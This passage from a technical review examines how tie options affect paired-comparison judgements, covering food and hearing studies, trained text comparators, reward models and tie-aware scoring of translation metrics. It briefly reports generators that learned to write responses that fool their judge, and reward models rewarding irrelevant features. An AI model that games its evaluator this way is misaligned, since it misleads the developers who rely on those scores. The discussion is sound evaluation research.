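*Corroborating the 2-AFC and 2-AC Thurstonian models* (2004) checks what happens to would-be ties in a different way. In two experiments, people compared salt solutions of different strengths or sparkling waters with different carbonation levels, both with and without a "no difference" answer. The researchers fitted a Thurstone-type model with an indecision zone to the three-way answers, rather than giving ties half credit, and a model without the zone to the forced answers. They then compared the two formats' estimates of d′, the gap between two products divided by the standard deviation of a single impression.

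| Pair | d′ from forced choice | d′ with "no difference" |
|---|---|---|
| Salt solutions | 1.66 | 1.54 |
| Sparkling water, pair 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Sparkling water, pair 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Sparkling water, pair 3 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

In every pair, d′ was equal or slightly larger in the forced format, but none of the differences between formats was statistically significant. The model for forced answers assumes that tasters always follow their leaning, so d′ would have been smaller in that format if tasters had guessed at random whenever they would have called a tie. Like the dot counts, this suggests that forced guesses carry information. It also shows that an analyst who models ties properly can get much the same d′ from either format, at least when the products differ in one simple way.

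Results looked very different with and without a tie option in a study of chest X-rays. In *Forced choice and ordinal discrete rating assessment of image quality*, Gur, Rubin and colleagues (1997) had three radiologists compare 140 pairs of images, each made up of a digitised X-ray and a copy compressed at roughly 60:1. The radiologists judged every pair once on a five-category scale that included "comparable" or "equivalent for diagnosis", and once by forced choice.

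On the scale, the radiologists chose "comparable" 88.5% of the time, but when they had to pick one image, they picked the uncompressed one 66.8% of the time, far more often than chance would produce in 420 choices. The scale ratings alone would have suggested that compression made almost no difference. Even if all the other 11.5% of ratings had favoured the uncompressed image, the radiologists must have picked it in at least 62% of the pairs they would have called comparable, again assuming that nothing else changed.

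With so many ties, giving each tie half credit would have been a poor way to detect the effect of compression. It could have matched forced choice only if nearly all the ratings that weren't ties had favoured the uncompressed image. If four in five of those ratings had, the researchers would have needed about three times as many ratings as forced choices.

That doesn't make the ratings wrong, because a radiologist may notice that one image is slightly crisper and still believe that both would lead to the same diagnosis. Forced choice sensitively tests whether people can see a difference, while the rating scale records whether they think it matters. A hospital deciding whether to compress its archive would care more about whether the difference matters, but it would also want to know whether the radiologists were right to think the images equivalent, which neither format tests. Similarly,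 if two chatbot replies differ only in layout, judges forced to choose might reliably favour the one with bullet points, and a developer could wrongly conclude from their consistency that the difference is important.

### Listening tests

The best evidence that a tie option makes judges more consistent with themselves comes from audiology. In *Paired-Comparison Hearing Aid Preferences*, Punch, Rakerd and Amlani (2001) had 15 people with normal hearing listen to speech against background noise through nine settings that emphasised high or low frequencies to different degrees. Listeners compared all 36 pairs of settings. In one version they had to choose which setting made the speech easier to understand, and in the other they could also answer "no preference".

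Both versions tended to lead to the same favourite setting, but a listener's favourite was significantly more reliable when "no preference" was available. This fits the idea that forced guesses add noise, since a few arbitrary choices between neighbouring settings that sound alike can decide which one finishes first. Only the favourite became more reliable, though, and overall reliability within and between sessions was high in both versions. The study had only 15 listeners, and Punch and colleagues reasonably concluded that the method deserved further study for fitting hearing aids.

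The result is about stability, not accuracy, since a listener's dependable favourite may not actually help them understand more words.

Christian Kaernbach tested accuracy more directly in a 2001 study of tone detection, which Jenadeleh and colleagues summarise. Six people tried to detect a brief 1,000 Hz tone in a burst of white noise. A computer adjusted the ratio of tone to noise after each answer to find the person's threshold, the faintest tone they could detect. Kaernbach split undecided answers evenly between right and wrong. Allowing undecided answers made the procedure slightly more efficient without making the estimated thresholds less reliable.

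An undecided answer may be especially useful in an adaptive procedure like this. After a lucky guess, the computer treats the tone as audible and makes the next one harder to hear, then works its way back after the listener makes a few mistakes. In an ordinary evaluation with a fixed list of pairs, a lucky guess adds noise to the total but doesn't affect which pair comes next.

### When there is almost nothing to see

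Xue and Wang (2012), in *Perceptual Quality Comparison Between Single-Layer and Scalable Videos*, tested whether scalable video looks worse than an ordinary encoding with the same resolution, frame rate and compression setting. A scalable video is encoded in layers, so that a phone with a weak connection can receive fewer of them. Ten people answered by forced choice, and six others could also answer "tie". Each person saw 27 pairs twice.

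The forced-choice group cast 276 votes for ordinary encoding and 264 for scalable encoding. The group that could declare a tie cast 38 votes for ordinary encoding, 47 for scalable encoding and 239 for a tie (74%). The difference between the encodings was not significant in either format. An even split under forced choice could mean that nobody saw a difference, or that people saw one and disagreed about which encoding was better. The high share of ties favours the first explanation.

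One pair shows how forced choice can produce an apparent difference by chance. For a heavily compressed clip of a city, 15 of 20 forced-choice votes went to the scalable version, just enough to meet Xue and Wang's 75% standard for a noticeable difference. If all the votes were coin flips, about one of the 27 pairs should reach 75% for either version, and this was the only pair that did. In the group that could answer "tie", the same pair received one vote for each version and ten ties.

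The smaller group also gave a more precise overall score. If the votes were independent, the margin of error on the win rate would be about 4.2 percentage points for the 540 forced votes and 2.8 for the 324 votes with ties counted as half. But with 74% ties, forced choice would be the better format if making people follow faint leanings roughly doubled the win rate's distance from 50%, as it may well have done for the radiologists. The video study can't show whether forced choice has this effect, because the two encodings may have looked the same to viewers, leaving no correct leaning to follow. The study also used different people in each format, which could explain some of the difference.

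### Preferences between identical products

A tie option can remove guesses only if people use it, and in the dot experiment they often didn't. When the choice was between 300 and 302 dots, people answered "not sure" on only 14% of pairs. When they did name an image, they were right 210 times and wrong 190 times, barely better than chance.

Food companies have studied this habit closely because they often need to know whether consumers will notice a cheaper ingredient. The industry has moved towards offering the option openly. According to Compusense's *Historical Developments in the ASTM Guide for Sensory Claim Substantiation* (2018), the 1998 edition of a standard guide for testing product claims recommended a forced-choice question, with interviewers accepting "no preference" from people who volunteered it, while the 2016 edition recommended printing that answer on the ballot. *Sensory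 Analysis and Consumer Research in New Meat Products Development* (Ruiz-Capillas, Herrero and colleagues, 2021) also recommends including the option because it gives researchers more information to interpret.

Most people state a preference between two samples of the same thing even when they can answer "no preference". Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, gave pairs of supposedly identical samples to more than 2,000 consumers. With potato chips, only about 30% answered "no preference", whether the option came first, second or third on the response sheet. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, found that a majority also stated preferences between identical orange juices and between identical chocolate chip cookies.

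Some of these preferences may be genuine, since two chips from the same bag differ slightly and the same juice can taste different on the second sip. People may also state a preference because the person asking seems to expect one, and answering "no preference" can feel like failing a test. Yoon, Kim and Lee (2020), in *Confirmation of odd sample bias in triadic design preference tests*, call this tendency preference bias, since it makes researchers overestimate how many people really have a preference.

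The size of the bias depends on who is answering. In *Biases in paired preference tests*, Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues (2019) gave identical grapefruit juices to 96 Americans and 192 Japanese people. The Americans answered "no preference" 24% of the time and the Japanese 9%. Jeon and colleagues had likewise found fewer such answers among Koreans than Americans. If ties receive half credit and forced guesses are coin flips, the share of judgements that a tie option makes unnecessary for identical samples equals the share of people who use it. On those assumptions, the option would have cut the number of judgements needed by about a quarter among the Americans and by less than a tenth among the Japanese.

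The wording of the ballot matters at least as much. When Jeon and colleagues offered two or three ways to express no preference, up to about 60% of people chose one of them, twice as many as with a single option. Asking people to rate each product and then treating equal ratings as ties also increased the number of ties. Kim and colleagues saw a similar but slight effect, and their six-point scale produced the fewest false preferences. They attribute this to the scale having fewer categories, which makes two ratings more likely to match, and not to any change in how people judged.

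### Using identical pairs as a baseline

Because the share of ties depends so much on the people and the ballot, food researchers use the placebo pairs described earlier as a baseline. They call the expected share of stated preferences between identical products an "identicality norm", and Christensen and colleagues point out that it can reveal differences that a win rate hides. Suppose that identical chips normally produce 35% preferences for each sample and 30% "no preference". A company then tests a new recipe on 100 people, and 45 prefer the new chips, 45 prefer the old ones and 10 have no preference. The win rate is 50%, as it would be if the recipes were indistinguishable. But identical chips should produce three times as many ties, so people probably can taste the difference and disagree about which recipe is better, in which case the company might do well to sell both.

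Christensen and colleagues also warn against treating the norm as exact. In the example, a standard chi-squared test that assumes the 35–30–35 split is known exactly gives 19. If the split came from another 100 tasters, the appropriate test gives 12.5, because it accounts for uncertainty in the norm. Both values are significant, but in closer cases the first test would produce too many false positives. The norm also has to come from similar people, since a company that applied an American norm to Japanese tasters would expect far too many ties.

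A more drastic approach is to remove people who state a preference between identical samples. *Paired Preference Tests* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2011) describes using placebo pairs to find them. If about 70% of people state a preference between identical chips, as in the experiments by Jeon and colleagues, one such pair would disqualify most of the panel. The people left might be more careful judges, or they might be more inclined to answer "no preference", and a placebo pair alone can't show which.

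## Trained comparators that can answer tie

How readily people call a tie depends on their habits and on how the question is worded. A comparator learns when to call one from training examples that its developer chooses. Zhou and Xu tested versions of their comparator with and without tie as a third answer. Their comparison is imperfect, but it is one of the few direct tests of a tie option in a trained judge.

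### Where the labels come from

The comparator is a version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. It takes a context, such as a friend's suggestion to go for a walk, followed by sample A and sample B. It outputs three probabilities that add up to 1, for A being better than B, worse than B, or indistinguishable from B in quality. In training, the penalty for each pair is −log p, where p is the probability that the comparator assigned to the correct label. The penalty is 0.36 when that probability is 70% and 2.30 when it is 10%.

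Human labels are expensive, so Zhou and Xu took most of their labels from simple rules. They labelled any human-written text as better than any generated one, and labelled two texts as a tie if both were human-written or both came from the same checkpoint (a copy of a model saved partway through training). From 100 human and 100 generated texts, these rules produce 10,000 pairs with a winner and 9,900 ties, whereas a classifier that labels single texts "human" or "machine" would have only 200 examples to learn from. The real number of pairs must be lower, because the two samples in a pair are supposed to share a context.

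These tie labels are true only on average. Two people's stories can differ greatly in quality, and the label means only that there was no reason to expect either to be better. A comparator trained on such pairs learns to call a tie when it can't tell which source a text came from, and may also learn to overlook some real differences in quality.

Zhou and Xu wanted the comparator to compare generators, but if the rules label every pair of generated texts a tie, it will learn to answer tie for all such pairs. They therefore added pairs of texts from different checkpoints of one generator and labelled the text from the later checkpoint as better. Since training doesn't improve a model at every step, they kept paired checkpoints at least 10% of the training run apart and never paired two from near the end of the run. They trained the comparator on widely separated checkpoints first, then on closer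 ones.

Finally, they fine-tuned the comparator on human judgements of 40 generated samples, the same ones they had used to measure agreement between judges.

### From many verdicts to one score

Zhou and Xu scored each sample by comparing it with 50 generated reference texts. The sample earned 3 points for each win, 1 for each tie and 0 for each loss. A sample with 20 wins, 15 ties and 15 losses would get 75 of a possible 150 points.

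This is not half credit, because a tie is worth only a third of a win. The table shows how much that can matter.

| Verdicts against 50 references | Points (3–1–0) | Wins plus half of ties |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ties | 50 | 25 |
| 25 wins, 25 losses | 75 | 25 |
| 10 wins, 35 ties, 5 losses | 65 | 27.5 |
| 22 wins, 4 ties, 24 losses | 70 | 24 |

The sample in the last row gets more points than the one above it, even though it loses more often than it wins and the one above wins twice as often as it loses. Football leagues adopted this scoring rule to discourage teams from settling for a draw, but there is no similar reason to prefer a story with mixed results to one that usually ties.

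Their other method was a skill rating. *Skill Rating for Generative Models* (Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) had already used Glicko-2 to rate image generators. The generators were trained against discriminators, which are models that distinguish generated images from real ones, and the tournaments matched generators against discriminators instead of each other. A generator won if the discriminator classified its image as real. There were no ties. An output of exactly 0.5, meaning the discriminator was undecided, counted as a win for the generator, and an output of 0.51 had the same effect as one of 0.99.

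Zhou and Xu rated text generators through a series of games. In each game, two randomly chosen generators responded to the same input, and the comparator judged the responses. Games continued until every generator had played at least 50 times and the order of the ratings had stopped changing.

They wrote that conventional rating systems don't support ties, although Elo and Glicko-2 both count a tie as half a win. Under their own rule, after a tie, the lower-rated player gains a fraction (for example, a tenth) of what it would have gained for a win, and the higher-rated player loses the same fraction of what it would have lost for a loss.

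The effect is easier to see in Elo's simpler arithmetic. In the earlier example, where chatbots rated 1600 and 1400 tied, half credit moved each rating by 8.3 points, while the new rule would move each by only 2.4. If the chatbots were rated 1501 and 1500, half credit would move each rating by less than 0.1, but the new rule would move each by 1.6, reversing their order. The two rules move ratings equally at a gap of about 39 points. Below that gap, the new rule moves ratings too much after a tie, which is a problem because closely rated chatbots are likely to tie often.

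### What averaging leaves in

Pooling 50 verdicts reduces random error but not the errors that the verdicts share. If a shared error shifts a sample's win rate by b, and luck gives each verdict a variance of σ², the expected squared error after k independent comparisons is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

Suppose a reply should win half its comparisons but wins 60% because the comparator overrates it. With 50 references and no ties, the random error is about 7 percentage points. With 5,000 references, it falls to about 0.7 points, but the score is still 10 points too high.

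Zhou and Xu's training rules could easily produce such a bias. The comparator was trained to rank human text above generated text, so it may have learned to reward incidental signs of human writing, such as typing errors. A generated reply with typing errors would then have an advantage over all 50 references.

### Agreement with human scores

Zhou and Xu tested the comparator on stories and on replies in everyday conversations. Twenty graduate students scored 2,000 samples from 1 to 5, and the table shows how closely each automatic method matched their scores (Spearman correlation). ADEM is a model trained to predict human scores. The human-or-machine classifier rates how human a text seems. BLEU counts word sequences shared with a human-written text, and perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model.

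| Method | Stories, single samples | Dialogue, single samples | Stories, systems | Dialogue, systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator, skill rating | 0.392 | 0.473 | 0.612 | 0.764 |
| Comparator, 50 references | 0.389 | 0.461 | 0.473 | 0.634 |
| ADEM | 0.162 | 0.353 | 0.291 | 0.541 |
| Human-or-machine classifier | 0.105 | 0.197 | 0.248 | 0.491 |
| BLEU | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.096 | 0.217 |
| Perplexity | 0.052 | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.071 |

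The comparator did best in every column, but its scores for single samples were not dependable, partly because the human scores were noisy. Each sample apparently had one human score, and if the kappa of 0.53 for direct scoring is a rough guide to reliability, even a perfect method would reach a correlation of only about √0.53 ≈ 0.73. The comparator's 0.473 for dialogue is well below that, even with pooling.

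The correlations are higher for systems because averaging over many samples removes noise from both the human and the automatic scores. For systems, the skill rating was clearly better than the average score against references, although the two were almost equal for single samples. One possible reason is that games between systems always compared two responses to the same input. The whole task used a single set of 50 references, so most of them must have been responses to other inputs.

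Zhou and Xu also used the comparator to decide when to stop training. They compared each new checkpoint with the previous two about 1,000 times and stopped once five checkpoints in a row had lost more comparisons than they won. Ties did not count toward either total. Over ten runs, the comparator picked the checkpoint that people rated best nine times, ADEM six times and BLEU three times. The average human scores of the chosen checkpoints were much closer, at 3.41 for the comparator and 3.15 for BLEU.

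### What removing the tie class did

Zhou and Xu retrained the comparator several times on the dialogue data, leaving out one ingredient each time.

| Version | Correlation with human scores, systems |
|---|---|
| Full comparator | 0.764 |
| Without checkpoint pairs | 0.728 |
| Without human-against-generated pairs and their ties | 0.697 |
| Without BERT's earlier training | 0.644 |
| Without human judgements | 0.602 |
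| Without the tie class | 0.557 |
| Without comparison | 0.491 |

The version without comparison is the human-or-machine classifier from the previous table, which also had no checkpoint pairs or human judgements to learn from. The comparator trained without human judgements is a fairer match for it, and was still clearly better, at 0.602. Taken at face value, comparison without ties is only slightly better than no comparison, and the tie class accounts for about three quarters of the total gain, but these results also reflect the difference in training data.

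The result for the tie class is harder to interpret, because nearly half of the pairs made from human and generated texts were labelled as ties. A comparator without a tie option can't learn from that label. Zhou and Xu don't say whether they dropped those pairs, which would have removed a lot of training data, or gave each one an arbitrary winner, which would have added a lot of noise. Either way, the versions with and without a tie option differed in what they learned as well as in what they could answer. Zhou and Xu don't separate these differences in their explanation. They credit the tie option both with preventing uncertain decisions and with teaching the comparator that texts from one generator tend to be of similar quality.

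Another row of the table shows that the version without human-against-generated pairs, which also lost the ties that came with them, still reached 0.697. If those were the only ties in the training data, losing them can't explain much of the fall to 0.557. But Zhou and Xu built the checkpoint pairs in a similar way, so these may also have included ties.

A cleaner test would be to train the comparator on all three labels, then ignore its tie probability and record whichever of "better" and "worse" is more likely. Any remaining difference would come from the answer format alone. Zhou and Xu don't report this test.

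It is also unclear how much of the difference could be chance. Zhou and Xu imply in some places that the correlations cover 20 systems and in others that they cover 100. If the two correlations were independent, the gap between 0.764 and 0.557 would be about 1.1 standard errors with 20 systems and 2.6 with 100. The true uncertainty is probably smaller because both versions judged the same systems, but the paper gives only one result per version and no repeated training runs.

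All the systems were variants of three designs from before 2018, and the dialogue examples include replies as clumsy as "No, it is not good." The comparator learned to separate human text from machine text and early checkpoints from late ones, which probably helps less when both samples are fluent and the difference is a factual error. A more recent test found the opposite, though with a prompted judge instead of a trained one. In *GenArena* (2026), removing the "tie" option raised an image judge's accuracy on pairs with a clear winner from 54.9% to 83.9%.

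### Rewarding a generator for beating itself

A companion paper used a similar comparator to train a generator. In standard adversarial training, a generator gets a reward when a discriminator mistakes its text for human writing. Early in training, the text is so poor that the generator gets almost no reward and has little to learn from. Later, it may find one kind of sentence that fools the discriminator and produce little else.

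Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Adversarial Learning with Comparative Discrimination for Text Generation*, instead rewarded a generator when its new sentence was better than one it had written earlier. Training started with these weights on the comparator's three probabilities:

$$\text{reward} = 1 \times P(\text{better}) + 0 \times P(\text{tie}) - 0.1 \times P(\text{worse})$$

As training went on, the weight on "better" fell to 0.8 and the penalty for "worse" grew to 0.2, which made the generator more cautious.

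Two examples show the effect. An early sentence, "a man holding a suitcase holding a phones", scored 0.018 with an ordinary discriminator but 0.561 when the comparator set it against an earlier sentence about "a men 's kitchen and a cow". A later, more fluent sentence about a woman on a bench scored 0.825 with the ordinary discriminator but only 0.086 when the comparator set it against the generator's earlier output, so the generator had little to gain by repeating it.

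Removing the tie class raised the perplexity of generated image captions from 231.3 to 291.5 (lower is better). On an artificial dataset, a combined measure of quality and diversity worsened from 14.29 to 14.85. Zhou and colleagues trained each version five times, and both differences are more than six standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The reward formula offers another possible explanation, which has little to do with how reliably the comparator judges. When the new sentence is exactly as good as the old one, a comparator with a tie class can put most of its probability on "tie", and the reward will be close to zero. A comparator with two answers has to split its probability evenly, and with the same weights the reward is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. The generator would then earn almost as much for no improvement as the suitcase sentence earned for a real one. If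 Zhou and colleagues kept the weights they had tuned for three answers, making the penalty for a worse sentence as large as the reward for a better one might have repaired much of the damage without a tie class. They say that the tie class provides a baseline for the reward.

Perplexity is also a questionable measure of success, since Zhou and Xu found almost no correlation between perplexity and human scores. People scored the full method's captions higher than those of rival methods (3.84 out of 5, against 3.26 for the best alternative), but they didn't score captions from the version without a tie class.

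Recent work on training generators gives ties a higher value. *MatrixReward* (2026) describes a judge that compares two responses on one criterion at a time and answers A, B or tie. A tie gives each side half a point, exactly halfway between a loss and a win. In the early stage of Zhou and colleagues' training, a tie was only 9% of the way from a loss to a win, and under the 3–1–0 rule it is 33%. The lower the value of a tie, the more a generator gains from a risky change that could make a response better or worse.

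### Learning to score essays from comparisons

In *LCES*, Shibata and Miyamura (2025) use two models to score student essays. A prompted language model compares two essays against a marking guide and outputs "Essay 1", "Essay 2" or "tie". It compares each pair in both orders, and the result is a tie unless the two verdicts agree on a winner. A small neural network called RankNet then learns to give each essay a score that fits these verdicts.

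RankNet takes as input an embedding of each essay, which is a list of numbers that summarises the text. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two essays' scores into p, the predicted chance that the first essay is better. The training target is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie. The penalty for a tie is smallest when p is 0.5, so training on a tie pulls the two scores together. RankNet therefore also gives ties half credit, and it has no separate tie class.

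Shibata and Miyamura used 5,000 pairs. For a topic with 180 essays, that gives each essay about 56 comparisons, close to Zhou and Xu's 50. The table compares the results with grades the same language model gave when asked directly. Both are scored by agreement with human graders, using a kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. ASAP contains essays by American school students, and TOEFL11 contains essays by people learning English.

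| Language model | ASAP, direct grade | ASAP, comparison | TOEFL11, direct grade | TOEFL11, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.429 | 0.617 | 0.133 | 0.536 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.315 | 0.635 | 0.170 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.194 | 0.670 | 0.021 | 0.633 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.426 | 0.630 | 0.122 | 0.658 |
| GPT-4o | 0.509 | 0.653 | 0.238 | 0.645 |

Comparison beat direct grading every time, often by a wide margin. In nine of ten cases, it also beat a more elaborate form of direct grading in which the model scores several traits separately. On ASAP, the best models trained on human grades for the same topic still did better, scoring up to 0.792.

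Some of the gain over direct grading may come from how the scores were scaled. Shibata and Miyamura stretched RankNet's scores so that the worst essay got the lowest possible grade and the best got the highest. A language model that ranks essays well but gives nearly all of them a 2 would have a low kappa, and stretching its grades in the same way might have raised its kappa considerably. They acknowledge that stretching gives the best essay the highest grade even if none of the essays is excellent.

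The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the tie option either. The closest test used the verdict from a single order, so conflicting verdicts no longer became ties. Kappa changed by at most 0.026, but the language model could still answer "tie".

RankNet also beat a Bradley-Terry model and Elo at every number of comparisons from 50 to 10,000. Those methods use only the comparison results, whereas RankNet also uses the text, so what it learns about one essay helps it score similar ones. It can also score essays that have not been compared with any others. When Shibata and Miyamura trained it on comparisons among 90% of the ASAP essays and scored the rest, kappa was 0.629, against 0.630 with direct comparisons. But RankNet also learns the judge's biases. If the language model favours long essays, RankNet will give every new long essay a higher score, even without new comparisons.

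### Current reward models

Most trained judges today are reward models, whose scores guide the training of a generator. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard method, which fits a Bradley-Terry model to pairs with one chosen and one rejected response. Such a model scores each response separately, whereas a pairwise reward model takes both as input together, as Zhou and Xu's comparator did.

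A model that takes both samples as input can judge them better than one that scores each separately. *ReinDriveGen* (2026) reports a test of both approaches on pictures of vehicles from generated driving scenes, with the same frozen image-recognition network in each model. The pairwise model predicted 95% of preferences on held-out pairs and beat the model that scored pictures separately. This comparison is better matched than Zhou and Xu's, because their classifier and comparator were trained on different data.

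Many recent pairwise models have no tie class. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), about chatbots that play characters, describes a 70-billion-parameter model that picks one of two replies. The developers used it only to calculate win rates and trained their chatbots with a separate model that scores single replies, partly to make it harder for a chatbot to exploit one judge's weaknesses. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trains a comparator on both orders of each pair, also with only two labels.

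In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), the judge has to name a winner but also gives each response a helpfulness score. Training rewarded the judge for picking the correct winner and scoring accurately, with a small penalty when the scores contradicted its choice of winner. A near-tie can show up as two close scores. Unlike a tie verdict, the scores also show whether the responses were both good or both bad.

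*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies generators trained against judges with consistent biases. Its pairwise judges chose between two responses and could not answer tie. Generators trained with a judge that answered without reasoning learned to score well with that judge but did not improve when scored by a stronger one. Generators trained with a judge that reasoned first scored better with the stronger judge, but one of them did well on a public benchmark by learning to write responses that fool judges.

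### Training on ties without answering "tie"

Developers of video generators have made the most use of ties recorded by human raters. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) reports that an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model often gave very different scores to two videos that raters had judged tied. With the Rao-Kupper model, the scores of tied videos moved close together, while those of clear winners and losers stayed far apart. *Reward Lightning* (2026) uses the same approach with the tie parameter fixed at 5, which assumes that people call a tie on two thirds of pairs in which the videos are equally good.

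*SoliReward* (2025) trains its reward model to give two good videos similar scores, but doesn't train it on ties between two bad ones. Without ties between good videos, a reward model may give a few of them extremely high scores for some irrelevant feature, and a generator trained on those scores will then learn to produce that feature. Two bad videos may have failed in different ways and to different degrees, so treating them as equal could make the model worse at telling videos apart.

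*EditReward* (2025) takes a different view of what a tie means. Two edited images may tie overall because one follows the instructions better and the other looks better. Its developers therefore turned each such tie into two training examples, one with each image as the winner, and report steadier training as a result. For a model with a single overall score, the penalty for the two examples together is

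$$-\log p - \log(1 - p)$$

which is smallest when p = 0.5. That is half credit with double weight, so the two labels can carry extra information only if the model also learns which aspect of quality each one refers to.

All four video and image models are trained on ties but output scores, and two scores with many decimal places are almost never equal. *IsoVRBench* (2026) tested nine reward models on pairs of videos, and VideoReward, the model from *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, never produced a tie. The other eight models produced ties on 0% to 61% of pairs. A developer who wanted three-way verdicts from VideoReward would have to choose how small a gap between scores counts as a tie.

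The ranking of those nine models depends on how the benchmark counts ties. VisionReward called a tie on 21% of pairs and was right on 71.3% of the rest. PickScore never called a tie and was right on 69.7%. VisionReward ranks above PickScore if ties are left out, but below it if ties count as errors (about 56%) or get half credit (about 67%). LiFT, which called the most ties, was right on only 50.7% of the pairs it decided. A judge that calls ties mainly on hard pairs should do well on the easier ones that remain, so LiFT's ties don't seem to have marked the pairs that were hard for it.

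*RewardBench 2* (2025) tests ties without requiring equal scores. Some of its questions have several correct answers, as "Name a prime number below 10" does. A reward model has to score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the correct ones. Scores of 2.0 and 1.8 for two correct answers and 0.5 for a wrong one would pass. Scores of 4.0, 1.8 and 0.5 would fail the second condition, and a generator trained on them would learn to prefer one correct answer over the other for no good reason. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out all 102 of these questions because they don't fit its format of one chosen response and several rejected ones.

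OpenAI's automatic grader for *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks such as legal memos and sales forecasts, can return a tie. It compares a model's work with a human expert's and records a win, tie or loss for the model as 1, 0.5 or 0. Agreement with human graders is 1 minus the difference between the two verdicts, so a tie counts as half right if the other verdict is a win. The grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. These figures are less impressive than they look because a grader that always answered "tie" would score at least 50%.

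The grader is based on GPT-5, and it agreed less with experts when judging the work of OpenAI's more capable models. The benchmark's developers link this to evidence that language models favour their own responses, a bias that adding more tasks wouldn't remove.

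## Ties in automatic metrics and language-model judges

Under GDPval's rule, an automatic judge can score 50% without ever picking a winner. If an evaluation leaves out every pair that people called a tie, a judge gets no credit for correctly calling a tie. Translation researchers test their automatic metrics, which are programs that score translations, by checking whether the scores rank translations in the same order as people's scores do. They repeat this test every year, so they have changed their rule for ties several times since 2010.

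Human ties are now common in these tests. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, examined the 2022 contest run by WMT, an annual conference on machine translation. Expert translators had marked errors, and a formula turned the marks into scores. Among pairs of English-to-German translations of the same passage, 53% had equal human scores, and in 40% of all pairs neither translation contained an error. The metrics differed widely in how often they produced ties. Metric-X, which outputs decimals, gave equal scores to 0.7% of the pairs. GPT-4, which was not in the contest but which Deutsch and colleagues added to their analysis, gave equal scores to 69.6% when prompted to grade each translation.

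### How Kendall's tau treats ties

Kendall's tau measures whether two sets of scores agree on the order of items. Let C be the number of pairs on which the metric and people prefer the same translation, and D the number on which they prefer opposite ones. The other pairs involve a tie, either in the human scores only ($T_h$), in the metric's scores only ($T_m$) or in both ($T_{hm}$). WMT has used several versions of tau, including these three:

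$$\tau_{13} = \frac{C-D}{C+D}, \qquad \tau_{10} = \frac{C-D-T_m}{C+D+T_m}, \qquad \tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_h)(C+D+T_m)}}$$

The first formula ignores ties. The second, which WMT used in most years from 2010 to 2020, penalises a tie by the metric as heavily as a wrong winner. The third, which WMT used in 2021 and 2022, adjusts for ties by both the metric and people. None of the formulas includes $T_{hm}$, so none rewards a metric for a tie that people also called.

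Deutsch and colleagues give an example with six translations that people scored 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, and another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Six of the 15 pairs are ties in the human scores. The first metric gets all six ties right and misorders one of the other nine pairs. The second metric orders those nine correctly but misses every tie.

| Measure | First metric | Second metric |
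|---|---|---|
| τ₁₃ | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| τ₁₀ | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| τ_b | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Pairwise accuracy with ties | 93% | 60% |

The last row is the measure that Deutsch and colleagues propose. It is the share of all pairs on which the metric gives the same three-way verdict as people:

$$\text{acc}_{eq} = \frac{C + T_{hm}}{C + D + T_h + T_m + T_{hm}}$$

The older measures also let developers raise a metric's score without improving the metric. Under τ₁₀, predicting a tie can only lower the score, so a developer can break every tie at random and guess right on about half of those where humans had a preference. Doing this to the MaTESe metric would have raised its score from −0.459 to about 0.15.

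The loophole in τ_b can instead reward ties. If a metric gives every translation of a passage the same score, τ_b is undefined for that passage, and WMT left such passages out of the average. A metric could therefore keep difficult passages out of its average by giving equal scores to all their translations. When Deutsch and colleagues sorted Metric-X's scores into a few wide bins, its correlation rose by a large margin, although the binned scores contained less information. The contest's results already showed a milder version of this problem. MaTESe scored 0.281 and Metric-X scored 0.270, but MaTESe's average covered 773 passages and Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the same 773 passages, Metric-X scored 0.296.

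### Choosing a threshold for ties

Pairwise accuracy would be unfair to metrics like Metric-X, whose decimal scores almost never match exactly. Tie calibration fixes this by choosing a threshold, ε, and treating any score gap up to ε as a tie. It tries the gaps that occur in the data as ε and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy. The five invented pairs below illustrate the procedure. A positive gap means that the metric prefers the first translation.

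| Pair | Score gap | People's verdict | Metric, ε = 0 | Metric, ε = 0.03 | Metric, ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.01 | Tie | First | Tie | Tie |
| 2 | −0.03 | Tie | Second | Tie | Tie |
| 3 | +0.06 | First | First | First | Tie |
| 4 | +0.10 | Second | First | First | Tie |
| 5 | −0.20 | Second | Second | Second | Second |
| Correct | | | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

With no threshold, the metric gives a winner for both pairs that humans judged to be ties. A threshold of 0.03 corrects both errors. Raising it to 0.06 turns the correct verdict on pair 3 into a tie, and raising it to 0.10 only changes pair 4 from the wrong winner to a wrong tie. The calibrated threshold is therefore 0.03.

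Deutsch and colleagues ranked 18 metrics on the contest's English-to-German data. GPT-4's grades came first under τ_b, fifteenth under τ₁₀ and sixth under pairwise accuracy with tie calibration. MaTESe, the other metric with many ties, came second, sixteenth and fourth. The rule for ties therefore affected these two metrics' rankings more than any plausible difference in how well they judged translations.

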